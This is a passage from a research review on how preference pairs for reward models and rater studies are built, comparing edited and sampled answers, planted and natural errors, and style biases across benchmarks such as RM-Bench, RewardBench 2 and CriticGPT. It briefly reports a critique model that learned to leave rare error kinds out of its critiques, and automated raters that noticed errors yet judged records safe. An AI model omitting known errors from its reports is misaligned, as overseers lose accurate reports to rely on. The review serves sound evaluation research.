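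Three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one make nine pairings. The "normal" accuracy is the average score on the three pairings whose styles match. The "easy" accuracy is the average on the three where the correct answer has more detail or formatting, and the "hard" accuracy is the average on the three where the wrong answer does. The table gives results for four of the reward models, averaged over chat, code, math and safety questions.

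| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM (Qwen2 7B) | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Results on a benchmark made only of edited pairs would resemble the normal column, where Skywork-Reward leads and SOLAR is last. SOLAR leads in the hard column because it has little or no bias toward long, formatted answers. The names "easy" and "hard" are based on the assumption that raters favor such answers, but SOLAR scores higher on the hard pairs than on the easy ones.

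The simple choice model predicts that a style advantage raises the log-odds by about as much as an equal disadvantage lowers them. For Skywork-Reward, the log-odds are 2.09 on easy pairs, 1.08 on normal ones and −0.14 on hard ones, so the shifts are 1.0 and 1.2. For BTRM, the shifts are 1.4 and 1.5. Treating correctness and style as separate terms therefore works fairly well for these two reward models, though the figures pool very different questions.

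Researchers could use the same method with human raters. After correcting a wrong answer, they could have a model write a longer or more formatted version of each text, check that the error remains in the wrong answer and does not appear in the correct one, and show raters several pairings. The error and its correction stay the same, so any change in the fooling rate comes from the rewriting. Researchers could then measure the effect of style with edited pairs, without using a separately sampled answer.

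Restyling did not fully equalize the answers' lengths. In the chat section, where GPT-4o added factual errors to correct answers, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351. The formatted versions average 489 and 423, so the wrong answers are about 16% longer in both styles, even in "normal" pairs. The concise versions both average 40 tokens, and the math answers are within four tokens of each other in every style.

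Some reward models give separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Liu and colleagues plotted these two scores for one such model, Nemotron 340B. The correctness scores of right and wrong answers were clearly separated only on safety questions, and overlapped heavily on math and code. A rater asked to judge only correctness may still be influenced by other qualities, as Wu and Aji also found with people.

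RM-Bench may also be better than RewardBench at predicting how well a reward model works in training. Liu and colleagues trained models with four reward models and compared the results with scores on both benchmarks. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). This is weak evidence that mismatched styles help a benchmark predict training results, because the comparison used only four reward models and the researchers chose hard accuracy for some tasks and normal accuracy for others.

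Three reward models took the math parts of all four benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench: human partner | RewardMath: model-written partner (converted to pairs) | JudgeBench: one model wrote both | RM-Bench: one model wrote both, nine pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 96.9% | 72% | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| InternLM2 20B | 95.1% | 82% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 7B | 94.9% | 84% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

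Skywork-Reward ranks first on two benchmarks and last on the other two. JudgeBench's ranking is uncertain because it has only 56 math pairs and its problems come from a different source. The other three benchmarks all use problems from MATH, so changing the answers was enough to move Skywork-Reward from first place to last.

### Same-model and different-model pairs in one benchmark

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, published in March 2026, includes sampled pairs from a single model and from two different models in one test. Four models answered questions about images several times, GPT-4.1 extracted the final answers, and the team paired correct answers with wrong ones. Each kind of pair has a set with short reasoning and a set with long reasoning, for 1,364 pairs in all.

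The team expects same-model pairs to be harder because their answers are closer in style, but two features of the design complicate the comparison. The team sampled at temperatures from 0.01 to 2.0 (temperature controls how random a model's wording is), so two answers from one model may differ more in style than if they had been sampled at the same temperature. The two kinds of pair also cover different questions, because a question that one model always gets right and another always gets wrong can only produce a different-model pair. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers should compare scores only on questions that have both kinds of pair.

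The benchmark also covers questions that no model answered correctly, which same-model pairs leave out. For these, the correct partner is only a line such as "Final Answer: X," shown beside a long, wrong chain of reasoning. Much like the bare corrections in the study by Sharma's team, this line gives raters no reason to believe the answer. If someone could correct the reasoning, an edited partner would explain the right answer at similar length.

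### Checking pairs for style shortcuts

Any set of pairs may contain a clue that lets a rater pick the correct answer without judging its content. In RewardBench's math pairs, for example, a rater could do well by choosing the shorter solution.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for such clues in *Personalized RewardBench*, a test of whether reward models can tell what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each question, one from a list of what the user cared about and the other under instructions to avoid those things. The team reports analyses that ruled out stylistic shortcuts, and had people score all 5,660 answers from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the user's wishes and the others 1.4 to 1.5, depending on the topic.

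The scores for general quality were closer but not equal. Factual accuracy averaged 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers and 4.6 to 4.7 for the others, and on one topic helpfulness averaged 4.97 against 4.30. The instruction to avoid the user's wishes therefore also lowered general quality. Most reward models also scored well above 50% without any information about the user, and the best reached 75.9%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what individual users want and what most readers like.

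Researchers can run three checks of this kind on any set of pairs, whether edited or sampled.

One check is to train a simple classifier on style features alone, such as length, number of headings and count of hedging words, and see whether it can pick the correct answer on questions it was not trained on. Comparing averages can miss style differences. JudgeBench's correct and wrong answers have almost the same average length, but the correct answer could still be longer in most math pairs and shorter in most coding pairs. The check also needs enough pairs. With 350, a classifier has to score above about 55% to be distinguishable from chance.

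Researchers can also have a model paraphrase both answers in the same plain voice and test the raters again. If their score changes, the original wording influenced their choices. A paraphrase may fix the error or add a new one, so someone has to check the paraphrases for correctness.

The remaining check is to withhold the information raters need to judge correctness, as Ma and colleagues in effect did by leaving out the user's history. Researchers could remove the sentence containing the error and its counterpart in the correct answer, then ask raters which remaining text they prefer. With a well-made edited pair, these texts are identical or nearly so, and the votes should split evenly. With a sampled pair, any departure from an even split measures how much the other differences between the answers affect raters' preferences.

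Researchers who find a shortcut should remove it or drop the affected pairs, unless they want to predict errors in a company's preference data, where raters can use the same shortcut.

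## Planted errors and errors models make themselves

Corrupting a correct answer usually takes less work than finding a wrong answer and repairing it, so many paired studies plant their errors. RM-Bench did this for its chat questions, and Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 for answers with errors in them, which is how "Floga" came about. Such pairs predict how raters handle a model's real mistakes only if raters catch planted errors about as often as natural ones. Often they don't, and either kind can be the easier one to catch.

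### Natural errors in RewardBench 2

The factuality part of *RewardBench 2* mixes natural errors with errors that models were told to make. For each question, Malik and colleagues combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones from a pool of nine models. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed.

The team tried three sources for the inaccurate answers: natural errors only, instructed errors only, and both. Reward models did worst on the natural errors, which the team took as a sign that reward models are good at noticing errors made on request. The team does not report the size of the gap. Whether all four answers came from one model or several made no clear difference, and scores under the different methods correlated above 0.85.

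Using only natural errors would have left too few questions. The final mix has 213 natural and 269 instructed cases, for a total of 482, seven more than the 475 questions the paper lists for this part.

Labeling mistakes could explain some of the gap. Suppose the labeling model misjudges 5% of all answers. If 20% of ordinary answers contain an error, then 17% of those it labels inaccurate are really correct. If 90% of the instructed answers contain an error, less than 1% of those it labels inaccurate are really correct. Reward models would then seem to do worse on natural errors partly because some of the answers labeled inaccurate are correct. Claude's check removes some of these cases, but not those where both models make the same mistake.

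### Errors in database answers

In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) examined a system in which GPT-5.1 answers questions by writing database queries. The system scores each answer and withholds those that score too low. The score combines fixed checks, such as whether every table in the query exists, with another language model's rating and the agreement among five separately sampled answers.

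The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The fixed rules caught every error of four kinds, including invented tables. Detecting the other four kinds requires a judgment about meaning, and the system withheld 70 to 90% of the answers that contained them. It withheld only 43.7% of the 410 wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had produced while trying to answer well.

The system also withheld many correct answers, so these figures are not directly comparable. The table shows each figure beside the share of correct answers withheld. For planted errors, the correct answers are the same answers before the errors were added. For GPT-5.1's own errors, they are all of its correct answers.

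| Error | Withheld with the error | Correct answers withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong time window | 90.0% | 41.7% | 48 points |
| Planted: wrong aggregate | 75.0% | 38.3% | 37 points |
| Planted: changed intent | 75.0% | 33.3% | 42 points |
| Planted: partial answer | 70.0% | 33.3% | 37 points |
| GPT-5.1's own errors | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8 points |

The score changed a lot in response to planted errors but barely at all in response to the model's own. The comparison in the last row is less controlled than the others because GPT-5.1's wrong answers come from different and probably harder questions than its correct ones.

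One reason for the gap is that the researchers planted the errors that the checks were designed to find. The checks for a misread question or a wrong formula each fired on at most 5.5% of GPT-5.1's answers, although 27% of the answers were wrong. Venkat and Anjali illustrate the harder kind of error with a query that counts the sites in one state that hold a certain chemical. It returns 2 instead of 213 because the organization stopped filling in the location column years ago. The query is valid and the arithmetic is right, so a checklist would not catch the error.

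Planting the errors also had side effects. When an error changed the query, GPT-5.1 rewrote its answer from the new results. The published counts imply that the system withheld 88 of the 240 original answers used for the four judgment-based kinds of error, but released 17 of those 88 once they contained an error. In those cases, the rewrite probably dropped an unsupported remark that had triggered a check.

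### Inserted bugs and reported bugs

In the CriticGPT study, which trained models to review code, planted errors were harder to critique than errors the model had made itself. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's code with bugs that ChatGPT had written and a person had reported while labeling training data. Human reviewers wrote complete critiques less often for the inserted bugs, which were also more severe.

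Both sets were selected in ways that favor this result. A person had already caught every reported bug, so that set leaves out the natural bugs that people miss. The contractors were told to check that a model reviewer missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts. This instruction made the inserted bugs noticeably subtler, although the team did not enforce it strictly.

Another experiment suggests that a set of reported errors leaves out many natural ones. The team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. Where CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, contractors reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

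The source of the bugs also affected how well models did against people. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on reported bugs. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, and one version learned to leave out of its critiques the kinds of error that were rare among them.

The same team also tried sampled pairs with natural errors. They ran a model many times on hard competition problems until they had a passing and a failing program for each. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing one and could not run the code. With enough sampling, the team found pairs that contractors struggled to tell apart, and critiques from an early model reviewer did not help them significantly. Tests identify the failing programs, so a bug can enter such a set without anyone noticing it.

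### The right error in the wrong place

Editors could try to plant the same errors that models make. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, where they trained three small models to fix their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training examples, they replaced one to four steps with wrong ones and followed each with an admission of the mistake and the correct step.

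They based the planted errors on mistakes they had seen models make, such as a dropped carry. To check that the planted errors matched real ones, they collected 100 multiplication errors from each model and, for each error, ran the planting program 10,000 times at the step where it had occurred. The program reproduced the exact error at least once in 95 to 99% of cases.

The trained models still did much worse on natural errors than on planted ones. The team took the natural errors from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of planted errors but 20% of natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of planted errors but 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake.

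Wu and colleagues attribute this to context. The program planted errors at random steps, whereas a model makes its own errors at steps that are hard for it, and those steps are likely to be hard for it again when it checks them.

The parallel with human raters is loose, because raters did not write the answers they judge. But where a model is wrong because many people are wrong, raters may miss the error too. To imitate a model's errors, an editor would have to match where they occur as well as what kind they are.

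The team also asked language models to plant realistic errors, but the text often included an admission of the mistake, or the mistake looked unnatural. Similar problems may have made the instructed errors in *RewardBench 2* easier to spot.

### What kind of error, and who planted it

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had GPT-4o plant errors in short explanations by inventing a fact, reversing a logical relationship, overstating a claim, or omitting a necessary condition. Most of the seven automated raters they tested scored above 90% on most of these four kinds of error. The same raters scored 61 to 85% on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, where the errors were made by the models themselves. Because the questions also differ, this gap only suggests that planted errors are easier to detect.

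The team also built a harder set of 139 pairs by having Gemini 2.5 Pro add a minor flaw to each correct answer and some true statements to each wrong one. The table shows how four of the raters did.

| Automated rater | All errors | Invented facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 81% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 67% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 27% | 52% |

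With 39 invented facts and 30 omissions, the margins of error are around 10 to 16 points. Even so, the mixture of errors clearly matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fooling rate would be about 24% if nine in ten errors were invented facts and the rest omissions, and 59% if the proportions were reversed. Researchers who know the natural mixture can reweight their results, but this does not help if planted and natural errors of the same kind differ in difficulty.

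Rating the errors for subtlety did not solve this problem. GPT-4o graded each planted error from 1 to 5, and the team had any error graded below 4 rewritten, up to three times. The grades correlated only weakly with how often raters were right (rank correlation −0.115). When a Claude model planted the errors instead, raters' scores fell by up to 40 points at matched subtlety grades, but their order stayed about the same for most kinds of error. Planted errors may therefore be adequate for ranking raters but poor for estimating how often any of them is fooled.

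Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted eight kinds of error in records of AI agents working with patient files, such as a tenfold change in a dose. Six automated raters judged each faulty record and its original separately. Ghafouri took the share of pairs in which a rater flagged only the faulty record and subtracted the share in which it flagged only the original. Raters that could see the full record scored 0.75 overall, and their scores by error type ranged from 0.45 for misreported clinical values to 0.93.

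Flagging every record does not raise a rater's score on this measure. When the raters saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records but could not tell faulty records from originals.

Some raters also noticed errors but let them pass. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts in which raters had judged a record safe although it contained a misreported value. In nine of them, the explanation acknowledged that the value contradicted the patient's file. In a paired study, these nine verdicts would count as cases where the error fooled the rater.

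The planted errors were spread fairly evenly over the eight kinds, but natural errors were not. A stricter checker flagged nine of the 587 unedited runs that had passed the benchmark's own grader. In all nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified this.

### The case for correcting edits

No fixed formula converts the rate at which planted errors fool raters into the rate for natural errors. Planted errors were easier to catch than natural ones in *RewardBench 2* and the database study, but harder to catch than reported ones in the CriticGPT study. In the study by Li and colleagues, changing the model that planted the errors moved scores by up to 40 points.

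A correcting edit avoids the conversion because it keeps the model's own error, in its original place and with whatever the model wrote to support it. This argument holds whether planted errors are easier or harder to detect, as long as they differ from the errors models make themselves.

Most of the evidence comes from automated raters. Only the CriticGPT study tested human reviewers on both planted and natural errors, and those reviewers wrote critiques instead of choosing between two answers. The difference between the two kinds of error could be smaller for people who choose between answers.

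Corrupting edits still suit some studies because the researchers know exactly what is wrong and where, and can plant equal numbers of each kind of error to learn which ones raters miss. But a study that aims to estimate how often a model's answers fool raters needs correcting edits.

### What a correcting edit can spoil

Researchers have to find an error before they can correct it. If they collect wrong answers from raters' complaints, they get errors like the reported bugs in the CriticGPT study, which people had already caught, so the fooling rate will be too low. They should use tests, reference answers or specialists to identify the wrong answers.

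An editor may also "correct" an answer that was right but labeled wrong. The edit then plants an error, and the study counts raters who prefer the original as fooled. After Venkat and Anjali rebuilt their labeling program, the new version relabeled 114 answers from wrong to right, more than a quarter of those first labeled wrong, and 18 from right to wrong. If raters pick the truly correct answer 73% of the time and 10% of the pairs have their labels reversed, the measured fooling rate is 32% instead of 27%.

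The repair itself may show. Suppose the question is how many moons Mars has, and a model answers:

> Mars has one moon, Phobos. It circles the planet about three times a day and is slowly spiraling inward.

Correcting only the first sentence gives:

> Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos. It circles the planet about three times a day and is slowly spiraling inward.

After the edit, "It" no longer refers to anything clear, and a rater may take the bad grammar as a sign of a careless answer, so the editor also has to change "It" to "Phobos". Longer answers can refer back to an error several times, and each reference the editor misses makes the correct partner look worse.

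Researchers can test for such traces. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize code with inserted bugs, and found that small models struggled while larger ones did better. The same test would work on repairs if researchers mixed edited partners with unedited correct answers and checked whether a classifier or a person could pick out the edited ones.

Editing can also introduce a second author into an answer. Malik and colleagues compared reward models built on three families of language model, using eight models' answers to 977 prompts. The reward models built on each family ranked that family's answers somewhat higher than the other reward models did. If GPT-4o repairs an answer by a Llama model, an automated rater's score may therefore reflect the change of author as well as the new fact. Human raters may also notice a change of voice, especially if a person has inserted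 a sentence into a model's prose.

One remedy is to give the model that wrote the answer the right fact and have it make the correction. Li and colleagues followed this principle when they restyled JudgeBench answers with GPT-4o, which had written them, to avoid what they call a "foreign style fingerprint." The model might still mention the correction in the text, much as some models admitted to the errors they were told to plant, so someone has to check every edit.

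Harmless edits can measure the remaining damage from editing. Ghafouri made 60 control records with changes that should not matter, such as an extra zero after a decimal, to check that raters were reacting to the errors and not to the editing. In a rater study, the editor could make a harmless change to each wrong answer, such as replacing a phrase with one that means the same, and raters could compare the result with the original. Both texts contain the same error, so the votes should split evenly unless the editing itself affects them.

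If 55% of raters prefer an original answer to a harmlessly edited version, editing lowers an answer's log-odds of being preferred by 0.2. A fooling rate of 33% with edited partners would then correspond to about 29% with edits that left no traces. This adjustment assumes that harmless edits leave as many traces as corrections do. The editor should therefore make the harmless edits about as large as the corrections, because smaller ones would make the adjustment too small.

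## Training on edited pairs and on sampled pairs

If an edited pair isolates correctness, a model trained on such pairs should learn to recognize correctness and ignore the features that usually accompany it. Several teams have trained models this way. Their results are only indirect evidence about rater studies, because the researchers supply the labels and no rater chooses between two answers. But the results do show what a model can learn from each kind of pair, including things the researchers did not intend.

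### Reviews edited until the label flipped

Counterfactually augmented data is a training set to which people have added edited copies of its texts, each with a different label from the original. Kaushik and colleagues collected such data for two tasks. In one, a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. In the other, natural language inference, it decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

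Crowd workers had to edit each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A worker might replace "worst" with "wildest" and raise a rating from 3 stars to 8. Two workers edited each of 2,500 reviews, taking about five minutes per review, and the team kept one version at random. The two workers often changed different words. Their edits overlapped by 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest, so a long text has many possible minimal edits.

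Models trained only on original reviews learned features that just happened to correlate with the label. A simple word-based classifier treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. An edited horror review keeps the word "horror" but has the opposite label, so the word no longer predicts the label in the combined data. The table shows accuracy for that classifier and for BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018.

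| Training reviews | Word-based classifier, original reviews | Word-based classifier, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The classifier trained only on edited reviews did badly on the originals, so editing does not remove accidental features from a text. Those features cancel only when the model is trained on both versions. The edits also left traces like those a clumsy repair leaves in an answer. BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time (chance is 50%).

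The team then tested the models on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. In 14 of 15 comparisons, covering five kinds of model on the three sources, training on the combined data gave higher accuracy than training on the same number of original reviews. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points, and one smaller model rose from 65.9% to 82.7% on Amazon reviews. However, the two models in the table lost one or two points on original film reviews.

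For natural language inference, workers edited either the first sentence or the second. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair labeled 60.2% of pairs correctly, compared with about a third by guessing, because some labels can be predicted from word choice alone. When the same amount of training data included edits, its accuracy fell to 44.0%, because the same second sentence now appeared with all three labels. With the same change in training data, the accuracy of BERT, which saw both sentences, rose from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with an edited first sentence and fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on ordinary pairs.

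### Features that editors leave alone

A model trained on edited pairs learns that the changed words matter. It may also learn that the unchanged words don't, since they appear with both labels. Joshi and He (2021) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that the unchanged words often do matter.

In one of their examples, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that two children near her are eating something. An editor turns this second sentence into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking." A word-counting model trained on the two versions gives weight only to the verb, so it learns to ignore numbers, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction.

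In the extreme case, editors break every implication by inserting a negation word such as "not." The model can then get all the training pairs right by detecting negation words, so training doesn't push it to learn anything else about meaning.

Joshi and He analyze this with a linear model. They distinguish robust features, whose relation to the label holds in every dataset, from spurious ones, whose relation to the label varies between datasets. If editors change every robust feature and no spurious one, a model trained on the originals and the edits gives the spurious features zero weight. If editors change only some of the robust features, training cannot distinguish the unchanged robust features from the spurious ones. Joshi and He prove that when the edited features carry too little of the total signal, the resulting model is worse than one trained without edits.

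They tested the argument by sorting the edits Kaushik's team had collected into types. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that had more training text, on either 700 ordinary sentence pairs and 700 edits of a single type, or a similar number of ordinary pairs alone. The table shows its accuracy on pairs with each type of edit.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Changed quantities | Negations |
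|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Ordinary pairs and word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary pairs and insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit helped on that type and hurt on the others. Training on whole-phrase replacements, the broadest type, hurt the others less. For a training set of fixed size, using a wider range of edit types also raised accuracy on MNLI, a different inference dataset.

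With all the edit types together, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% on ordinary data. The stronger RoBERTa scored 70.0% after training on edited data and 73.8% on ordinary data. In a test with growing amounts of training data, edits helped only below about 2,000 examples. Editors also used negation so often that they strengthened an existing bias. On a test with misleading negation words, models scored 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

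A year before this criticism, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proposed an explanation for why edits help. In their simplest model, one feature determines the label, and a hidden common cause links it to a second feature that has no effect on the label. If the first feature is measured perfectly, a linear regression gives the second zero weight. If the first is measured with error, the second gets some weight because it carries information about the first. When every effect and variance in the model equals 1, including the variance of the measurement error, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0.

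Changing the first feature independently of the second breaks the link between them, so the second gets zero weight even if the first is measured poorly. The team compares poor measurement to a language model's imperfect grasp of a text. Similarly, a reward model that judged correctness badly and length perfectly would learn to rely on length if the two were still linked.

They tested this by damaging the training data. If editors change the words that determine the label, replacing those words with random ones should do the most harm in new domains. When the team replaced every edited word in the film reviews, a word-based classifier's accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp reviews. When they replaced the unedited words, accuracy fell by about 10 points on film reviews and rose by 1.5 on Yelp. They did not find this pattern when an automatic method chose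 which words counted as important.

Human edits also worked better than automatic ones as training data. BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews after training on human edits, 80.0% after training on original reviews alone, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with four automatic rewriting methods. Those methods date from 2017 to 2020, and current language models rewrite text much better.

This defense and the later criticism are compatible, because the label depends both on the words that editors change and on words that they leave alone. For rater studies, the criticism is another reason to include errors that a small edit cannot correct.

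### Corrected segments and repeated samples

Two projects on models that describe images, run by overlapping teams, come close to comparing edited pairs with sampled ones. The first is *RLHF-V*, in which annotators corrected the false segments of descriptions. The team divides the difference Y between a preferred answer and a rejected one into three parts:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n

Y_p is the preferred behavior, such as describing only what the image shows. Y_s is non-robust bias, the superficial features that happen to accompany preferred answers, such as certain words. Y_n is linguistic variance, the many ways of wording the same content. A model that learns Y_s will exploit it. Y_n makes the other two parts harder to detect without misleading the model, so training needs more data. In the simple choice model, Y_p corresponds to correctness, while Y_s and Y_n together make up the style difference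 Δ. Y_s points the same way across pairs, while Y_n averages out.

Correcting only the false segments should leave little besides Y_p. The team used 1,400 prompts and trained with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO minimizes

−log σ(β × [m(y_w) − m(y_l)]), where m(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

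Here σ is the logistic function, π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the frozen starting model. The formula is Bradley-Terry with β × m(y) as the score, which rises as training makes the answer more likely. The variant gives each corrected word five times the weight of an unchanged one.

On 146 image questions, the share of answers in which people found a false statement fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. About half of that drop came from also training the model on ordinary questions and answers about images, which alone brought the share down to 65.1%. Ordinary DPO, without the extra weight on corrected words, reached 57.5%. The difference between 55.5% and 57.5% is three answers out of 146, which is weak evidence that the weighting helps.

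The team also replaced its corrections with 2,200 pairs from another project, LLaVA-RLHF, in which people had only ranked whole answers. The model improved more slowly on the ranked pairs, and with 200 corrected pairs it made false statements about as often as with roughly ten times as many ranked ones. This favors edited pairs, but the datasets came from different projects and may differ in more than how they were labeled.

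In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead sampled both answers in a pair from the same model, changing only the random seed. They call this strategy "deconfounded" because both answers come from the same distribution and so tend to share a style. In the three-part split, it removes most of Y_s but leaves Y_n.

Another language model broke each answer into claims, turned each claim into a yes-or-no question about the image, and counted the claims it rejected. The answer with fewer rejected claims became the preferred one. The team then dropped pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers differed by less than a word.

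Yu and colleagues tested the sampling strategy by training LLaVA 1.5 7B on three versions of the data. The table gives the share of the model's image descriptions that mention an object not in the image, and its accuracy on a separate test of yes-or-no questions. Before this training, the figures were 54.5% and 73.5%.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Descriptions with an invented object | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions |
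|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction of another model's answer | That model's uncorrected answer | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| Sampled from the model in training | Sampled from the model in training | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Human correction of another model's answer | Sampled from the model in training | 25.7% | 73.3% |

Same-model pairs did best by a wide margin, but the comparison with edited pairs was unfair. The answers that people corrected came from a few other models, and the team found that those models' errors had little in common with LLaVA's. The edited pairs therefore taught LLaVA to avoid mistakes it seldom made. A fair test would have people correct LLaVA's own answers.

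The bottom row is more informative about pair construction. Its pairs combine a careful human correction with LLaVA's own wrong answer, so the two texts have different authors. Training on these pairs did not change the model's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the pairs taught it superficial patterns. Still, adding the human-corrected pairs to the sampled ones improved the model further.

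### Rewriting answers to train a reward model

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces Crome, a method that uses a language model as the editor. The language model first lists the qualities that should decide a comparison, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The reward model trains on ordinary preference data and only those new pairs that were difficult for a first reward model.

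Rewrites also change things they weren't meant to. Making an answer clearer, for example, may also make it longer. Crome's remedy, which is simpler than the double rewrite in *RATE*, is to attach the same two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the reward model learns that the extra length has no value by itself.

The team compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. On RewardBench, Crome had the highest average for all three base models, each trained in two ways. With Gemma 2 9B and the Bradley-Terry formula, the standard model scored 79.1%, RRM 83.5% and Crome 85.5%. Crome beat RRM by 10.9 points on safety questions but trailed it by 3.3 on the hard chat pairs.

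The tie-labeled pairs also contributed to this result. When the team left them out, the reward model did worse than every version that included some.

One of Crome's alternative tie-labeled pairs resembles the three-way design's comparison of two correct answers. A language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one while keeping the rejected answer's style. The three-way design measures the effect of style, while Crome trains the reward model to treat that effect as zero. The version of Crome with these pairs did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's judgments survive changes such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

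### What shared text contributes to training

Pairs that differ in only a few words are efficient for measuring correctness, but they provide little training signal for DPO. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each conditioned on the words before it. Both answers are identical up to the first edit, so the terms for those words in m(y_w) and m(y_l) cancel and contribute nothing to training.

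In the anthem pair, everything up to "is by" cancels. The names do not cancel, and the text after them does not cancel exactly, because the same words now follow different names. The sentence about Baltimore in 1814 is probably more likely after Key than after Smith. Part of the DPO update will therefore make that sentence more likely after Smith and less likely after Key, which has nothing to do with who wrote the tune.

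Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, studied this problem in models that read a text and fill in records in a fixed format. A correct and a wrong record may differ in a single label and share all the brackets, field names and quotations. *TAB-PO* describes two failures of DPO on such pairs. DPO spreads its updates over the shared formatting instead of concentrating them on the label. It also rewards only the gap between the two answers, so the gap can improve while the correct answer becomes less likely. In an invented example, training lowers the probability of the right label from 30% to 20% and that of the wrong label from 60% to 10%. The gap has moved in the right direction, but the model now gives the right label less often.

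Their method adds a second term to the DPO loss:

λ × average of −log p(word)

The average covers only the words of the correct answer that the model currently gives a probability below a chosen threshold, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term raises the probability of these words directly, regardless of how the probability of the wrong answer changes.

Fodeh's team made the wrong records by corrupting correct ones. For 60% of them, the team ran the model on held-out data, counted which labels it confused, and planted those confusions in proportion to their frequency. Experts supplied the other 40%, drawing on ambiguities they had met while labeling. These planted errors should resemble natural ones more closely than invented errors do, although the model did not make them in these particular records.

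The researchers tested six models on a dataset of clinical communication. One measure was the F1 score for broad categories, which penalizes both missed and spurious labels. Compared with the models before preference training, ordinary DPO changed this score by between −5.1 and +3.4 points, and the new method raised it by 1.3 to 6.6 points. Across this dataset and one of scientific papers, the new method beat the best of six rival methods in 39 of 42 comparisons. A few labels determine whether a record is right or wrong, so the gains may be smaller for free-form answers, where wording also matters.

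Machine translation has long produced edited pairs as a by-product, because translators correct machine output. The corrected text is better than the original by construction, so nobody has to compare the two. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) used such corrections for preference training and got the best results when the model had first learned to imitate the corrected translations. Fodeh's extra term is also a form of imitation, and in both cases the preference loss worked better alongside training that made the corrected text more likely.

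These problems do not count against edited partners in rater studies, where no model has to learn from the pairs.

### Teaching an automated rater which differences count

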